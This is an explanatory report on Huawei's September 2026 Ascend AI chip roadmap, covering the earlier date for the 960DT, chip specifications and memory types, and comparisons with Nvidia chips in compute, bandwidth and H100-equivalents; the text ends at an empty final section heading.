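# Huawei's September 2026 Ascend AI chip roadmap

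## Background: Huawei's Ascend chips and the terms needed to judge them

Ascend is a line of AI chips from Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and electronics company. Huawei sells them on cards, in servers, in room-sized machines and as a cloud service, and they are the most prominent Chinese alternative to chips from Nvidia, the American market leader. On 17 September 2026 Huawei announced that its next model, the Ascend 960DT, would be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned, and promised a new generation every year. Caijing's *华为全联接大会2026启幕* (2026) carries the company's own account of that day. Most of the technical figures for these products come from Huawei's speeches and data sheets, and understanding them requires knowing some technical terms.

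The main speeches take place at Huawei Connect, the company's yearly Shanghai conference, where it shows its products to customers and partners. Forrester's review of the 2025 event, *Huawei Connect 2025*, describes visitors from Latin America, Africa, Europe and the Middle East, and treats the product launches as declarations of independence from Western technology.

David Wang (Wang Tao in Chinese), who gave the 2026 keynote, is a deputy chairman of Huawei and its rotating chairman, a post the deputy chairs take in turn. Eric Xu held the post in September 2025, when he presented the chips planned up to 2028, and in 2019, when he launched the Ascend 910. Liao Heng, a senior scientist in Huawei's chip business, makes the technical case. Senior scientists in that business seldom speak in public. *Western chip giants could hit their limits* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Huawei's chief semiconductor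 scientist did so in August 2026, warning that Nvidia and its Western peers were running into physical limits.

### What an AI chip does

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights. Running the model mostly means multiplying other numbers by those weights and adding up the results, billions of times for each word. An ordinary processor does only a few of these calculations at a time. An AI chip is built almost entirely for this arithmetic, with thousands of small circuits that work at the same time. Nvidia calls its AI chips GPUs, Huawei calls its chips NPUs (neural processing units), and the term "accelerator" covers both.

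Engineers measure such a chip's speed in FLOPS, or floating-point operations per second, where one operation is a single multiplication or addition. One PFLOPS is a thousand trillion operations per second, and one EFLOPS is a thousand PFLOPS. Data sheets give the peak speed, which the chip would reach if its circuits never had to wait for data. In practice they often wait, so arithmetic speed alone is a poor guide to the chip's performance.

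According to the research group Epoch AI, people sometimes use "chip" to mean one piece of silicon, called a die, and sometimes to mean the finished device. On Huawei's roadmap, a chip is the finished device, a package that may hold several dies. Manufacturers cannot make a single logic die much larger than about 850 square millimetres, so designers who want more computing power put two or more side by side in the package. The memory sits next to them. Leading AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of ordinary memory dies stacked on top of one another and connected to the logic dies by thousands of very short wires. These wires run through an interposer, a layer of silicon underneath the dies that carries little except copper wiring.

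Four quantities therefore limit what a chip can do: arithmetic speed, memory capacity, memory bandwidth, and the bandwidth of the links between chips. Memory capacity, in gigabytes, determines how much of a model one chip can hold before the operator has to split the model across several. Memory bandwidth, in terabytes per second, is the rate at which weights move from memory to the arithmetic circuits. Link bandwidth determines how well many chips can share one job. A chip can be strong on one of these and weak on another, and which weaknesses matter depends on the workload.

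### Why fewer bits give a bigger number

AI chips can work with numbers of different lengths. FP16, FP8 and FP4 are floating-point formats of 16, 8 and 4 bits. Suppose a chip's wiring delivers 64 bits to its multipliers each clock cycle. Those bits can carry eight 8-bit numbers or sixteen 4-bit ones. If each multiplier can split in two to handle the shorter numbers, the chip performs sixteen multiplications in the time it took to do eight, which doubles its advertised speed without adding any silicon.

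Formats with fewer bits are less precise. Eight bits can represent at most 256 different values and four bits only 16, so each weight has to be rounded much more coarsely. Many models tolerate this when they answer questions, but training is more sensitive to it. Huawei has designed its own formats to reduce the loss of precision, and says that one of them, the 8-bit HiF8, is nearly as precise as FP16.

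In Huawei's published figures, chip speed roughly doubles each time the number of bits is halved. The Ascend 910 of 2019 ran at 256 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 512 trillion on 8-bit integers, according to Telecompaper's *Huawei launches Ascend 910 processor, MindSpore AI computing framework* (2019). Glenn Lockwood's technical reference on the Ascend family, citing Huawei's white paper, lists the newer Ascend 950PR at 486 TFLOPS (trillion operations per second) at FP16, 919 at FP8 and 1,784 at FP4. Those steps fall slightly short of doubling because each total combines large matrix units and smaller vector units. The vector units' listed 32-bit speed of 27 TFLOPS suggests that they contribute a constant 54 TFLOPS or so to each total. If so, the matrix units' share doubles almost exactly, from 432 to 865 to 1,730.

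A chip's speed is therefore nearly meaningless without its number format, and comparing speeds across formats can be badly misleading. Huawei states speeds of 1 PFLOPS in FP8 and 2 PFLOPS in FP4 for the 950 series. Epoch AI puts the FP8 figure at roughly half that of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. Comparing Huawei's FP4 figure with Nvidia's FP8 figure would wrongly make the two chips look about equally fast.

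### Training, prefill and decode

Training produces the model's weights. The model predicts the next piece of a text, then the software measures the error and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. Training repeats this across trillions of words. Inference is the use of the finished model. In the first stage, prefill, the chip processes the user's prompt. In the second, decode, it generates the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

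The two stages strain a chip in opposite ways, as a rough calculation shows. A hypothetical model has 100 billion weights in FP8, which take up 100 gigabytes. It runs on a chip with a peak of 1 PFLOPS and memory that delivers 4 terabytes per second. Each token requires about two operations per weight, one multiplication and one addition, or about 200 billion in total.

In prefill the whole prompt is available from the start, so the chip can fetch a batch of weights once and apply them to every token before it fetches the next. A prompt of 10,000 tokens takes 2,000 trillion operations, or two seconds at peak speed, while fetching all the weights once takes 25 milliseconds, so faster memory would hardly help.

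Decode speed is limited by memory bandwidth rather than arithmetic. The chip must finish each token before starting the next, and for every token it must read all 100 gigabytes of weights again. Reading them takes 25 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes 0.2 milliseconds. The arithmetic circuits are therefore idle more than 99% of the time, and the user gets at most 40 tokens per second. With memory of 1.6 terabytes per second, the maximum is 16. Doubling the arithmetic speed would not noticeably change either figure, but storing the weights in four bits would raise both by halving the amount of data to read.

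Real systems are less wasteful than this because operators serve many users at once, and reading the weights once produces a token for each user. But the chip must also store intermediate results from each user's conversation so far (the KV cache) and read them again at every step. Decode therefore still depends on memory bandwidth, and long conversations also use up memory capacity.

Training needs plenty of arithmetic and also fast links between chips. Developers spread the training of a leading model over tens of thousands of chips, which must continually exchange results to keep their copies of the weights in step. Epoch AI notes that communication grows with the number of chips, and that arithmetic circuits sit idle while they wait for data from elsewhere. Xu (2025) described similar demands in his keynote, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*. He grouped prefill with recommendation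 systems, the software that picks products or videos for a user, as work that needs arithmetic more than memory bandwidth, and grouped decode with training as work that needs fast memory and fast links. Huawei's current generation has separate chips for these two groups.

### From the 910 to the 950

The first Ascend chip, the 310, came out in 2018. The 910, a chip for training with a maximum power draw of 310 watts, followed on 23 August 2019. Xu introduced it as the most powerful AI processor in the world. Three months earlier, the US government had put Huawei on its Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell to it. Xu told journalists at the launch that he did not expect the restrictions to be lifted (Fortune, 2019).

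He was right, and the restrictions grew. US rules now cut Huawei off from foreign HBM, from the best lithography machines (which print circuits onto silicon), and from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. Huawei therefore designs its chips for the older manufacturing processes available in China and tries to compensate by connecting more of them. Xu said so openly in 2025. The reasoning is sound provided the chips can exchange information quickly enough, a condition that AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) adds.

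Huawei won its first large Chinese corporate customers with the successor, the 910B, which Chinese companies were buying by 2023. Both the 910B and the 910C ran inference in early 2025, when the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model and demand on Huawei's cloud jumped. The 910C has two logic dies in one package. It became well known mainly as a component of the Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD, launched in March 2025. SuperPoD is Huawei's name for a group of chips connected by a fast network so that they work as one machine, and this one holds up to 384 chips. Huawei had deployed more than 300 of these machines by September 2025 and, according to Caijing, more than 1,000 a year later.

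The 950 generation comes in two versions that share the same logic die but differ in memory. The 950PR, for prefill and recommendation, has cheaper, slower memory than the 950DT, which is for decode and training. The table compares both with the 910C.

| | 910C | 950PR | 950DT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main role | Training and inference | Prefill, recommendation | Decode, training |
| First available | 2025 | March 2026 | September 2026 |
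| Logic dies | Two of about 665 mm² | Two of about 400 mm² | Same as 950PR |
| Peak at 16 bits | About 0.78 PFLOPS | 0.49 PFLOPS | Not stated |
| Peak at FP8 | Not supported | 0.92 PFLOPS | 1 PFLOPS (announced) |
| Peak at FP4 | Not supported | 1.78 PFLOPS | 2 PFLOPS (announced) |
| Memory | 128 GB | 128 GB | 144 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | About 3.2 TB/s | 1.6 TB/s | 4 TB/s |
| Links to other chips | About 0.8 TB/s | 2 TB/s | 2 TB/s |

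*Die sizes are from Epoch AI and the 950PR's speeds from Lockwood. The other figures are Huawei's or follow from them: the 910C's speed is the 300 PFLOPS of a full SuperPoD divided by 384, its memory bandwidth is twice the 950PR's, and its link speed is the 950's divided by 2.5.*

The 950PR is almost 40% slower than the 910C on 16-bit numbers, and its memory delivers data at half the rate. Its logic dies are also 40% smaller in area, so the amount of 16-bit arithmetic per square millimetre hardly changed. Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank the dies because small ones are easier to make without defects on a less mature process. The 950PR improves on the 910C by adding support for the shorter FP8 and FP4 number formats and by having links two and a half times as fast.

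Sources disagree about what type of memory the 950PR uses. Huawei calls it HiBL 1.0 and describes it as a low-cost HBM of its own design, and press reports have repeated that description. Epoch AI believes it is probably not HBM but something closer to LPDDR, a cheaper type of memory with lower bandwidth. Epoch AI cites the memory's low speed and a purported photograph of the chip in which the memory modules sit too far from the logic dies for HBM. The photograph may not be genuine, but the bandwidth figure comes from Huawei, and it matters more to anyone planning to run a model than whether the memory is classed as HBM.

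Huawei has kept to its dates for this generation. Xu had promised the 950PR for the first quarter of 2026, and it appeared on 20 March on a plug-in card, the Atlas 350. TrendForce's *Huawei Debuts Atlas 350 on Ascend 950PR with In-house HBM* identifies the card as the first product of the 2025 roadmap. The card has 112 gigabytes of memory and reaches 1.56 PFLOPS at FP4, whereas Xu had spoken of 2 PFLOPS for the 950 series. It uses a reduced version of the chip, with 28 processing cores instead of 32, but even the full version comes out about 11% below 2 PFLOPS.

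The 950DT was due in the fourth quarter of 2026 and arrived slightly early. In September, Huawei and the Shanghai branch of China Telecom, a state-owned operator, started up a liquid-cooled cluster with room for 1,024 of the chips, and a second site opened in the southern port of Shantou in November, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). Huawei's cloud division also began renting out time on Ascend 950 clusters to customers in China on 30 September and to customers abroad on 30 November, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026).

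## What Huawei announced in September 2026 and what was moved forward

David Wang's keynote on 17 September 2026 was mostly about data centres, though it also covered phones, cars and telecom networks. He presented a SuperPoD using the upcoming Ascend 960 chips, new optical parts to connect it, and 11 chips designed around UnifiedBus, Huawei's protocol for linking processors, memory, storage and switches. He also gave new dates for the Ascend chips. According to DoNews' *华为汪涛全联接大会2026演讲* (2026), Wang said that development of the 960 was ahead of expectations, and that the 960DT, successor to the 950DT, would be ready in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third. The 970 and 980 would follow in 2028 and 2029.

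The table compares these dates with the roadmap that Eric Xu presented a year earlier.

| Chip | Roadmap of September 2025 | Position in September 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Q1 2026 | On sale since March 2026 | On time |
| 950DT | Q4 2026 | First cluster running in September 2026 | Slightly early |
| 960DT | Q4 2027 (one date for the whole 960 generation) | Q1 2027 | Three quarters earlier |
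| 960PR | Q4 2027 (the same date) | Q3 2027 | One quarter earlier |
| 970 | Q4 2028 | 2028, no quarter given | None announced |
| 980 | Not listed | 2029, no quarter given | New |

Huawei's own texts agree that the 960DT was originally due in the fourth quarter of 2027. Xu said in 2025 that the Ascend 960 would be available then, and moving that date forward by Wang's three quarters gives the first quarter of 2027. Press reports that give another original date are mistaken. Xu did not mention separate versions of the 960, as Tencent Tech notes in 华尔街见闻's *华为“韬定律”新进展* (2026). The headline figure of three quarters applies only to the 960DT. The 960PR moves forward by one quarter, and Huawei has not announced an earlier date for the 970.

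Wang also promised a new generation every year, as Xu had in 2025, when he said computing power would double with each one. Earlier Ascend generations came further apart. The 910 appeared in 2019, Chinese companies were buying the 910B by 2023, and the 910C followed in 2025. So far Huawei has managed the yearly pace once, from the 910C to the 950PR.

The new dates make the release cycle less regular for buyers of training chips. Under the 2025 plan, they could expect a new chip in the fourth quarter of each year: the 950DT in 2026, the 960 in 2027 and the 970 in 2028. Now the 960DT comes about half a year after the 950DT, and if the 970 still arrives in the fourth quarter of 2028, it will follow seven quarters later. Huawei also plans to release the 960DT before the 960PR, reversing the order in which it released the 950PR and 950DT.

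### The 970 and the 980

Huawei has published few details of the last two chips on the roadmap, the 970 and 980. Xu said in 2025 that some of the 970's specifications were still undecided, but that Huawei aimed to double the 960's arithmetic speed and link bandwidth and raise its memory bandwidth by at least half. That would bring the 970 to 4 PFLOPS at FP8. Wang said a year later that arithmetic speed would keep doubling with the 970 and 980, so the 980 should reach about 8 PFLOPS. He also promised large improvements in memory and links, but the published account of the keynote has no figures for them.

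Wang said that these chips would draw on the "tau law", a design principle that Huawei's He Tingbo had presented at an engineering conference in May 2026. For decades the industry has improved chips mainly by shrinking transistors. Huawei (2026) proposes shortening the time that signals take to travel through a chip or a larger system. Engineers write this time as the Greek letter tau.

LogicFolding, one technique that follows from this, divides a circuit among several stacked layers of silicon. Huawei is trying it first in a phone processor, the Kirin 2026. TrendForce's *Huawei Expands Tau Scaling Law V2 Paper* reports that the first Ascend chip to use it will be the 990, around 2030, so the 970 and 980 will have to double their speed without it.

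Most of the improvement will probably have to come from putting more silicon in each package. Epoch AI expects the 970 to use a newer process from SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, that fits about 20% more transistors into the same area. If nothing else changed, doubling the arithmetic speed would require roughly 1.7 times as much logic silicon per chip. Larger packages are harder to assemble and each failure wastes more parts, so the 2028 date depends heavily on the companies that package the chips.

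### What "ready" means

A date on a chip roadmap can refer to any of several stages, often months apart. Engineers finish the design and send it to the factory. Some months later, the factory returns first silicon, a small batch of chips that the engineers test for faults. If they find a serious fault, they revise the design and wait for another batch. When a version works, the company can give samples to customers and finish the boards, cooling and software the chip needs. It then puts the chip on sale, though large-scale supply may take several more months.

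"Ready" is not a standard name for any of these stages, and the word in Huawei's Chinese text, 就绪 (*jiuxu*), could describe a chip that has passed its tests or one that customers can order. Press reports were less careful. AsiaOne wrote that Huawei would "launch" the chips in those quarters. The Chinese financial journalist 董 (2026), in *华为全联接大会*, used 发布, which means "release" or "announce". The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), published on the morning of the speech, described the 960 chips as commercially available in 2027, without giving a quarter.

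How much time Huawei has gained depends on what it means by "ready". In 2025, Xu told customers when chips would be "available". If "ready" means a stage before sale, Huawei is comparing an old sale date with a new date for an earlier stage, and part of the nine-month gain comes from the change of wording.

In 2025, Huawei scheduled the 950DT and its SuperPoD for the same quarter, and did the same for the 960 and its SuperPoD, which were both planned for the fourth quarter of 2027. The 960DT is now due to be ready in the first quarter of 2027, but the first 960 SuperPoDs go on sale in the third quarter with air cooling and in the fourth with liquid cooling, according to 董. Customers who want a complete machine therefore get it at most one quarter earlier. The version Wang presented is also smaller, with 4,096 chips, while the 2025 plan allowed for up to 15,488.

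Huawei could still sell the 960DT earlier on plug-in cards or in ordinary servers. It brought the 950PR to market on a card. No such product for the 960DT appears in the published account of Wang's keynote, so customers do not yet know in what form it will first be sold.

### How Huawei kept its dates for the 950

Of the generations on the published roadmap, only the 950 has reached customers. The 950PR met its deadline with eleven days to spare, and Epoch AI believes it was already in mass production by then. Six months later, supply was still limited. Xu told foreign journalists on 17 September that the volume on the market was "not very big", according to a summary of the meeting in LiveNews.co.nz's *Huawei Pioneers a New Computing Architecture for the AI Era* (2026).

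Huawei tried to bring the 950DT forward too. TrendForce's *Huawei Brings Forward Ascend 950DT Deployment to August* (2026) reports that Chen Lin, who runs Huawei Cloud's business in China, said in June that the chip would be running on the company's cloud in August, ahead of its fourth-quarter date. It is unclear whether Huawei met that target. The first known cluster started up in September, and the cloud division's commercial service was not due to open in China until September 30. TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026) describes that service as running on clusters of 1,024 chips.

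Huawei kept its published dates for both chips, but some of the products fell short of what it had announced. The first 950PR card used a reduced version of the chip, and Epoch AI assumes that the 950DTs shipping in 2026 have 96 gigabytes of memory instead of 144, since Huawei lists both versions. The SuperPoD for the 950DT, also due in the fourth quarter of 2026, was announced with up to 8,192 chips, but the machine Huawei showed in July had 1,024.

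On the same day, Wang said in his keynote that Ascend 950 SuperPoDs were in commercial use at scale, while Xu told the journalists that SuperPoDs with the 950DT were still "under testing" and that large-scale supply would start at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Both statements could be true if Wang was counting machines with the 950PR, which Xu had said in 2025 would also go into SuperPoD servers. Xu's answer is the better guide to the 950DT because he named the chip and conceded that customers were still waiting.

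Sources also differ on which machines are included in the figure of more than 1,000 in use. 董 writes that Huawei has deployed more than 1,000 SuperPoDs of the 950 model. DoNews applies that figure to the older 910C machines, in a sentence that gives no number for the 950. AsiaOne reports a total of more than 1,000 machines for over 370 customers and notes that Wang did not break it down.

On Xu's timetable, the 950DT takes roughly three to five months to go from its first cluster to large-scale supply. If the 960DT reaches a similar first stage in the first quarter of 2027 and takes as long, customers could buy it in large quantities between about April and August, which would fit the third-quarter sale date of the first 960 SuperPoDs. That would be well ahead of the 2025 plan, under which the chip would first have become available in the fourth quarter of 2027 and probably not have been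 available in large quantities until 2028.

It also means that large-scale supply of the 950DT begins at about the time its successor, the 960DT, is due to be ready. Xu does not seem to expect the 960DT to take over quickly, since he told the journalists that much AI training would move to 950DT SuperPoDs from 2027. The 950DT is therefore likely to be Huawei's main training chip for most customers for at least the first half of that year, regardless of the 960DT's progress.

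### Why the 960DT is early

Huawei says development went faster than planned, which is plausible. Epoch AI expects the 960's logic dies to be made with the same SMIC process as the 950's, and expects most of the speed gain to come from larger dies, more dies per package, or both. If so, Huawei's engineers would already know the process and would not have to wait for SMIC to finish a new one. Packaging could still delay the chip, because a larger package can fail in more ways.

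The DT version may now come first because of memory supply; progress in design does not explain the change. Epoch AI thinks Huawei led with the 950PR because CXMT, China's largest memory manufacturer, could supply plenty of ordinary memory at the start of 2026 but very little HBM. The 950DT, which needs HBM, had to wait for CXMT to expand production. Starting the next generation with the DT version would make sense if Huawei now expects enough HBM for at least a modest launch. But Huawei has not given this as a reason, and it may have decided that customers want training chips more urgently.

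In the article on 华尔街见闻, Tencent Tech suggests a commercial reason: Huawei wants customers to start evaluating the 960DT sooner. Before committing to thousands of chips, large buyers test them with their own models and check cooling, fault recovery and the work of moving their software. A buyer planning purchases for late 2027 could do this with a 960DT in the spring, which the old schedule would not have allowed. This explanation is compatible with Huawei's own, and it would explain why Wang said when the chip would be ready but not when it would go on sale.

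None of these explanations implies that Huawei will make more chips. Xu told the journalists that the company "can only supply based on how much that's produced", and that he hoped its suppliers would expand faster. If Epoch AI is right about the shared process, the 960DT will compete with the 950DT for SMIC's production lines, and probably for HBM as well. Making many 960DTs would then require Huawei to make fewer 950DTs in early 2027, just as it begins to supply them at scale.

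As of early December 2026, there appear to be no public reports of 960DT samples reaching customers or of any change to the dates Huawei announced in September. Epoch AI's model assumes five months from the start of work on a memory wafer to a finished Ascend chip. By that rough estimate, new memory for 960DTs finished by the end of March 2027 would have had to enter production by about the end of October 2026. If it did not, and Huawei has no suitable memory in stock, "ready" in the first quarter can refer only to test chips or a small first batch.

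## The Ascend 960DT and 960PR, and how they compare with Nvidia's chips

The 960 generation keeps the split Huawei introduced with the 950, with a DT version for decode and training and a PR version for prefill and recommendation. Nvidia sells its flagship chips for all of these jobs, so the gap between the two companies' chips depends on the Huawei version and the workload.

### Why each generation has two chips

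In 2025, Xu gave the commercial reason for putting cheaper memory in the prefill chips. Software agents were sending models ever longer prompts, so the computing needed before the first token of an answer kept growing. Customers who bought chips with top-grade HBM for that work would leave much of the memory's speed unused. Epoch AI sees China's shortage of HBM as a second motive, since using cheaper memory for prefill saves HBM for decode and training.

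The chips differ in how many operations they can perform in the time it takes to read one byte from memory. The higher this ratio, the better a chip suits prefill rather than decode. At FP4, the 950PR's announced 2 PFLOPS and 1.6 terabytes per second work out to 1,250 operations per byte. The ratio is 500 for the 950DT, which has the same arithmetic speed but faster memory, and about 417 for the 960DT.

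Nvidia's B300, the top Blackwell model, has a ratio of about 1,690 operations per byte, and Rubin, the next generation, has a ratio of about 1,590. Both have very fast memory, but Nvidia has added even more arithmetic capacity. Comparing a DT chip with them on arithmetic alone means judging it on work that Huawei leaves to the PR.

The 950PR has a much closer match among Nvidia's chips, which Epoch AI identifies as the RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell. That card also reaches 2 PFLOPS at FP4 and reads memory at 1.6 terabytes per second, using the type of memory found in graphics cards. Epoch AI would not be surprised if American AI companies were already using it for prefill.

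Splitting the work means the operator has to decide in advance how many chips of each type to order. If users start sending longer prompts or asking for longer answers, one group of chips will be overloaded while the other sits idle. After prefill, the system also has to move each conversation's KV cache from a PR chip to a DT chip, which takes up link bandwidth. A large operator with steady traffic can manage this more easily than a company with a few dozen chips.

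### What is new in the 960's specifications

Wang gave the 960DT's specifications on stage in September. According to *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场* (李, 2026), the chip will reach 2 PFLOPS at FP8 and 4 PFLOPS at FP4, with up to 288 GB of HBM and up to 9.6 TB/s of memory bandwidth.

All four figures match the 2025 plan. Xu had given the same two speeds for the 960 and promised twice the memory capacity of the 950, and Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined* had already listed 288 gigabytes and 9.6 terabytes per second. Xu had also spoken of doubling the memory bandwidth, but doubling the 950DT's 4 terabytes per second gives only 8, so 9.6 is a larger increase than he described. In September, Huawei brought the chip forward without lowering any of these specifications.

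The figures for the new SuperPoD mostly match those for the chip. Huawei advertises 8 EFLOPS at FP8 for 4,096 chips, or 1.95 PFLOPS each, which fits the 960DT. It also advertises up to 1 petabyte of HBM, or 244 gigabytes per chip. At 288 gigabytes each, the total would be 1.18 petabytes. Huawei may have rounded down, or it may plan to use less memory per chip.

The 960PR is the main change to the roadmap. Wang said it would reach 8 PFLOPS at FP4, while the 2025 plan had a single Ascend 960 at 4 PFLOPS. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*, put the doubling in his headline. 李's account of the speech doesn't give the chip's FP8 speed, memory size or memory bandwidth, which are needed to interpret the FP4 figure.

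The 950PR and 950DT share a logic die and have the same announced speed. The 960PR is supposed to be twice as fast as the 960DT at FP4, so the two are unlikely to contain the same amount of the same logic. Huawei may be putting about twice as much silicon in the PR package, in which case the 960PR's FP8 speed should also double, to about 4 PFLOPS. Or it may have added circuits that handle only four-bit numbers and left the FP8 speed near 2 PFLOPS. Huawei may also be measuring the two chips differently, since chip companies sometimes quote a doubled speed that assumes the chip can skip multiplications by zero. The published figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

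The missing memory bandwidth figure also matters. To keep the 950PR's ratio of 1,250 operations per byte, an 8-PFLOPS chip would need 6.4 terabytes per second, four times what the 950PR has and more than the 950DT has with HBM. If Huawei stays with cheap memory and bandwidth falls well below that, the 960PR will be more specialised than its predecessor, fast on long prompts but slow at nearly everything else.

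How useful the 8 PFLOPS will be also depends on how many models run well with four-bit numbers. The 960 generation will support HiF4, Huawei's four-bit format, which Xu described as more precise than other companies' FP4. If HiF4 preserves their models' accuracy, developers can use the full speed in prefill. Otherwise they will have to use FP8, and the 960PR's FP8 speed is unknown.

Some of the chips customers receive will be slower than the announced models. Manufacturing always produces some chips with faulty or slow cores, and companies sell these as lower grades, a practice called binning. Lockwood lists the 950DT with 36, 32 or 28 matrix cores, the units that do most of the arithmetic, and only the 36-core grade reaches 2 PFLOPS at FP4. If Huawei offers the 960DT with the same range of cores, the lowest grade will reach about 3.1 PFLOPS instead of 4.

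In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) explain that Huawei grades both memory and logic and pairs weaker memory with weaker logic, whereas Nvidia grades only the logic. They also tested a 950PR with 28 matrix cores. In one part of the test, the chip followed a chain of memory addresses in which each read supplied the next address, so it could not read ahead. The measured time was about 134 nanoseconds with up to 18 copies running and 182 with 56, then jumped to 391 with 64. That pattern fits a chip with 56 vector cores, two for each matrix core, because any further copies have to wait for a second round. Timing each core separately produced two groups, which match the two logic dies. Independent testers have therefore confirmed the layout of the 950PR, but nobody outside Huawei can yet confirm that of the 960.

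### The chips side by side

| | 950DT | 960DT | 960PR | Nvidia H100 | Nvidia B300 | Nvidia Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP8, PFLOPS | 1 | 2 | Not given | 1.98 | See note | See note |
| FP4, PFLOPS | 2 | 4 | 8 | Not supported | 13.5 | 35 |
| Memory | 144 GB or 96 GB | Up to 288 GB | Not given | 80 GB | 288 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 4 TB/s | 9.6 TB/s | Not given | 3.35 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 22 TB/s |
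| First shipment | First cluster in September 2026 | "Ready" in Q1 2027 | "Ready" in Q3 2027 | 2022 | 2025 | Due in second half of 2026 |

*Huawei's figures are its announced peaks. The Nvidia speeds and the bandwidths of the B300 and Rubin are from Epoch AI, whose production estimates also imply an average of about 7.7 PFLOPS at FP8 for the chips Nvidia makes in 2026, mainly B300s and Rubins. Nvidia's memory sizes are those of the standard versions.*

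The dates in the last row refer to different events: a first running cluster for the 950DT, readiness for the 960 chips and shipments for Nvidia's chips.

Epoch AI dates the first Rubin racks to the second half of 2026 and counts Rubin in Nvidia's 2026 production. Rubin Ultra, the next step, has reportedly been delayed, with its denser racks now due in 2028. Nvidia also plans to start shipping Feynman, the generation after Rubin, that year. Huawei's chips should therefore compete mainly with Rubin during 2027, with large numbers of Blackwell chips still in use.

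### How the gap changes with the measure

The table below divides Nvidia's figure by Huawei's, first for the chips of 2026 and then for the generation after them.

| Measure | B300 compared with 950DT | Rubin compared with 960DT |
|---|---|---|
| FP4 speed | 6.75 times | 8.75 times |
| Memory capacity | 2 times | Equal |
| Memory bandwidth | 2 times | 2.3 times |
| FP4 speed per dollar | 3.4 times | No price for the 960DT |
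| Memory bandwidth per dollar | Equal | No price for the 960DT |

At FP8, the 950DT is about half as fast as an H100, and the 960DT will match it. The average Nvidia chip of 2026 is nearly eight times as fast as the 950DT and almost four times as fast as the 960DT.

In decode, which of these ratios applies depends on how many users share each reading of the weights. Producing one token for one user takes two operations per weight, and an FP4 weight occupies half a byte, so each user needs four operations for every byte the chip reads. The 950DT can perform 500 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, so arithmetic becomes its limit only at about 125 users. The B300 reaches that point at about 420 users. Below 125 users, memory bandwidth limits both chips and the B300 is twice as fast. Above 420, arithmetic limits both and the B300 is 6.75 times as fast. The same calculation for the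 960DT and Rubin gives Nvidia an advantage of 2.3 times below roughly 100 users, rising to 8.75 times above roughly 400.

Real workloads tend to stay closer to the lower ratio than these user numbers suggest. In long conversations, reading each user's KV cache can take up much of the memory bandwidth. Many recent models also use only some of their weights for each token, so each weight serves only some of the users. Both effects keep memory bandwidth the limit at higher user counts, which helps Huawei's DT chips.

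Huawei's chips compare much less favourably in prefill. The hypothetical model with 100 billion weights needs 2,000 trillion operations to read a 10,000-token prompt. At peak FP4 speed, that takes one second on a 950-series chip, half a second on a 960DT and a quarter of a second on a 960PR. Nvidia's B300 takes about 0.15 seconds and Rubin about 0.06.

The price comparison is weak because Epoch AI found no authoritative price for the 950DT. It assumes about $20,000, against roughly $40,000 for a B300. If the 950DT costs $30,000 instead, the B300's advantage in FP4 speed per dollar rises from 3.4 to about 5 times, and Huawei also falls behind on bandwidth per dollar. The 960DT has no known price, but Huawei would have to sell it for about $12,000 to match the B300 on FP4 speed per dollar. It could charge $48,000 and still match the B300 on bandwidth per dollar.

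Forrester notes that US export controls block access to Nvidia's high-end chips, so few Chinese buyers can choose between those and Huawei's. Their practical alternatives to Huawei's chips are a weaker Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market, if they can get one, or another Chinese chip.

Huawei has compared its Atlas 350 card with one of those weaker chips, the H20. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator* applies Huawei's claim of a 2.87-fold advantage to the card's FP4 speed of 1.56 PFLOPS. The H20 doesn't support FP4, so the ratio can't be a comparison of FP4 speeds. The claim appears to be correct for 16-bit speeds, since the card's 425 TFLOPS is 2.87 times the H20's 148 TFLOPS.

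### The H100-equivalent

Epoch AI adds up the computing power of different chips in H100-equivalents. A chip's H100-equivalent is its peak dense FP8 speed divided by the H100's, which is 1,979 TFLOPS. Dense speeds do not assume that the chip can skip zeros. By this measure, a 950DT equals about half an H100 and a 960DT almost exactly one. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips in 2026 with the combined computing power of 23 million H100s, an average of 3.9 H100s per chip.

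This unit can rank Huawei's older chips above its newer ones. The 910C does not support FP8, so Epoch AI divides its 16-bit speed by the H100's 16-bit speed of 989 TFLOPS. By that method, a 910C equals about 0.79 of an H100, well above the newer 950DT. That figure is reasonable for 16-bit work, but an H100 doubles its speed when it switches to FP8 and a 910C cannot, so a 910C running an FP8 model equals only about 0.4 of an H100.

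Epoch AI's median estimate of Huawei's 2026 total, 880,000 H100-equivalents, includes about 430,000 of the older chips. Counting each of these as 0.4 H100-equivalents would cut the total by a fifth, to about 710,000.

The H100-equivalent also leaves out FP4 speed, so the 960PR's count depends on its FP8 speed. If that is half its FP4 speed, as on the 950, the chip will count as two H100s. If Huawei added only four-bit circuits, it will count as one, the same as the 960DT, and the total won't reflect the 960PR's FP4 speed, the most important new figure on the roadmap.

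Epoch AI acknowledges that the unit leaves out memory, the links between chips, the type of work, the speed each user requires and software quality. It partly compensates with a second calculation that uses memory bandwidth instead of arithmetic. On that basis, a 950DT is worth about 1.2 H100s and a 960DT about 2.9. A forecast of Chinese computing power in H100-equivalents is therefore a better guide to training and prefill than to how many tokens Chinese companies will be able to generate.

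### The three-to-four-year lag and the new dates

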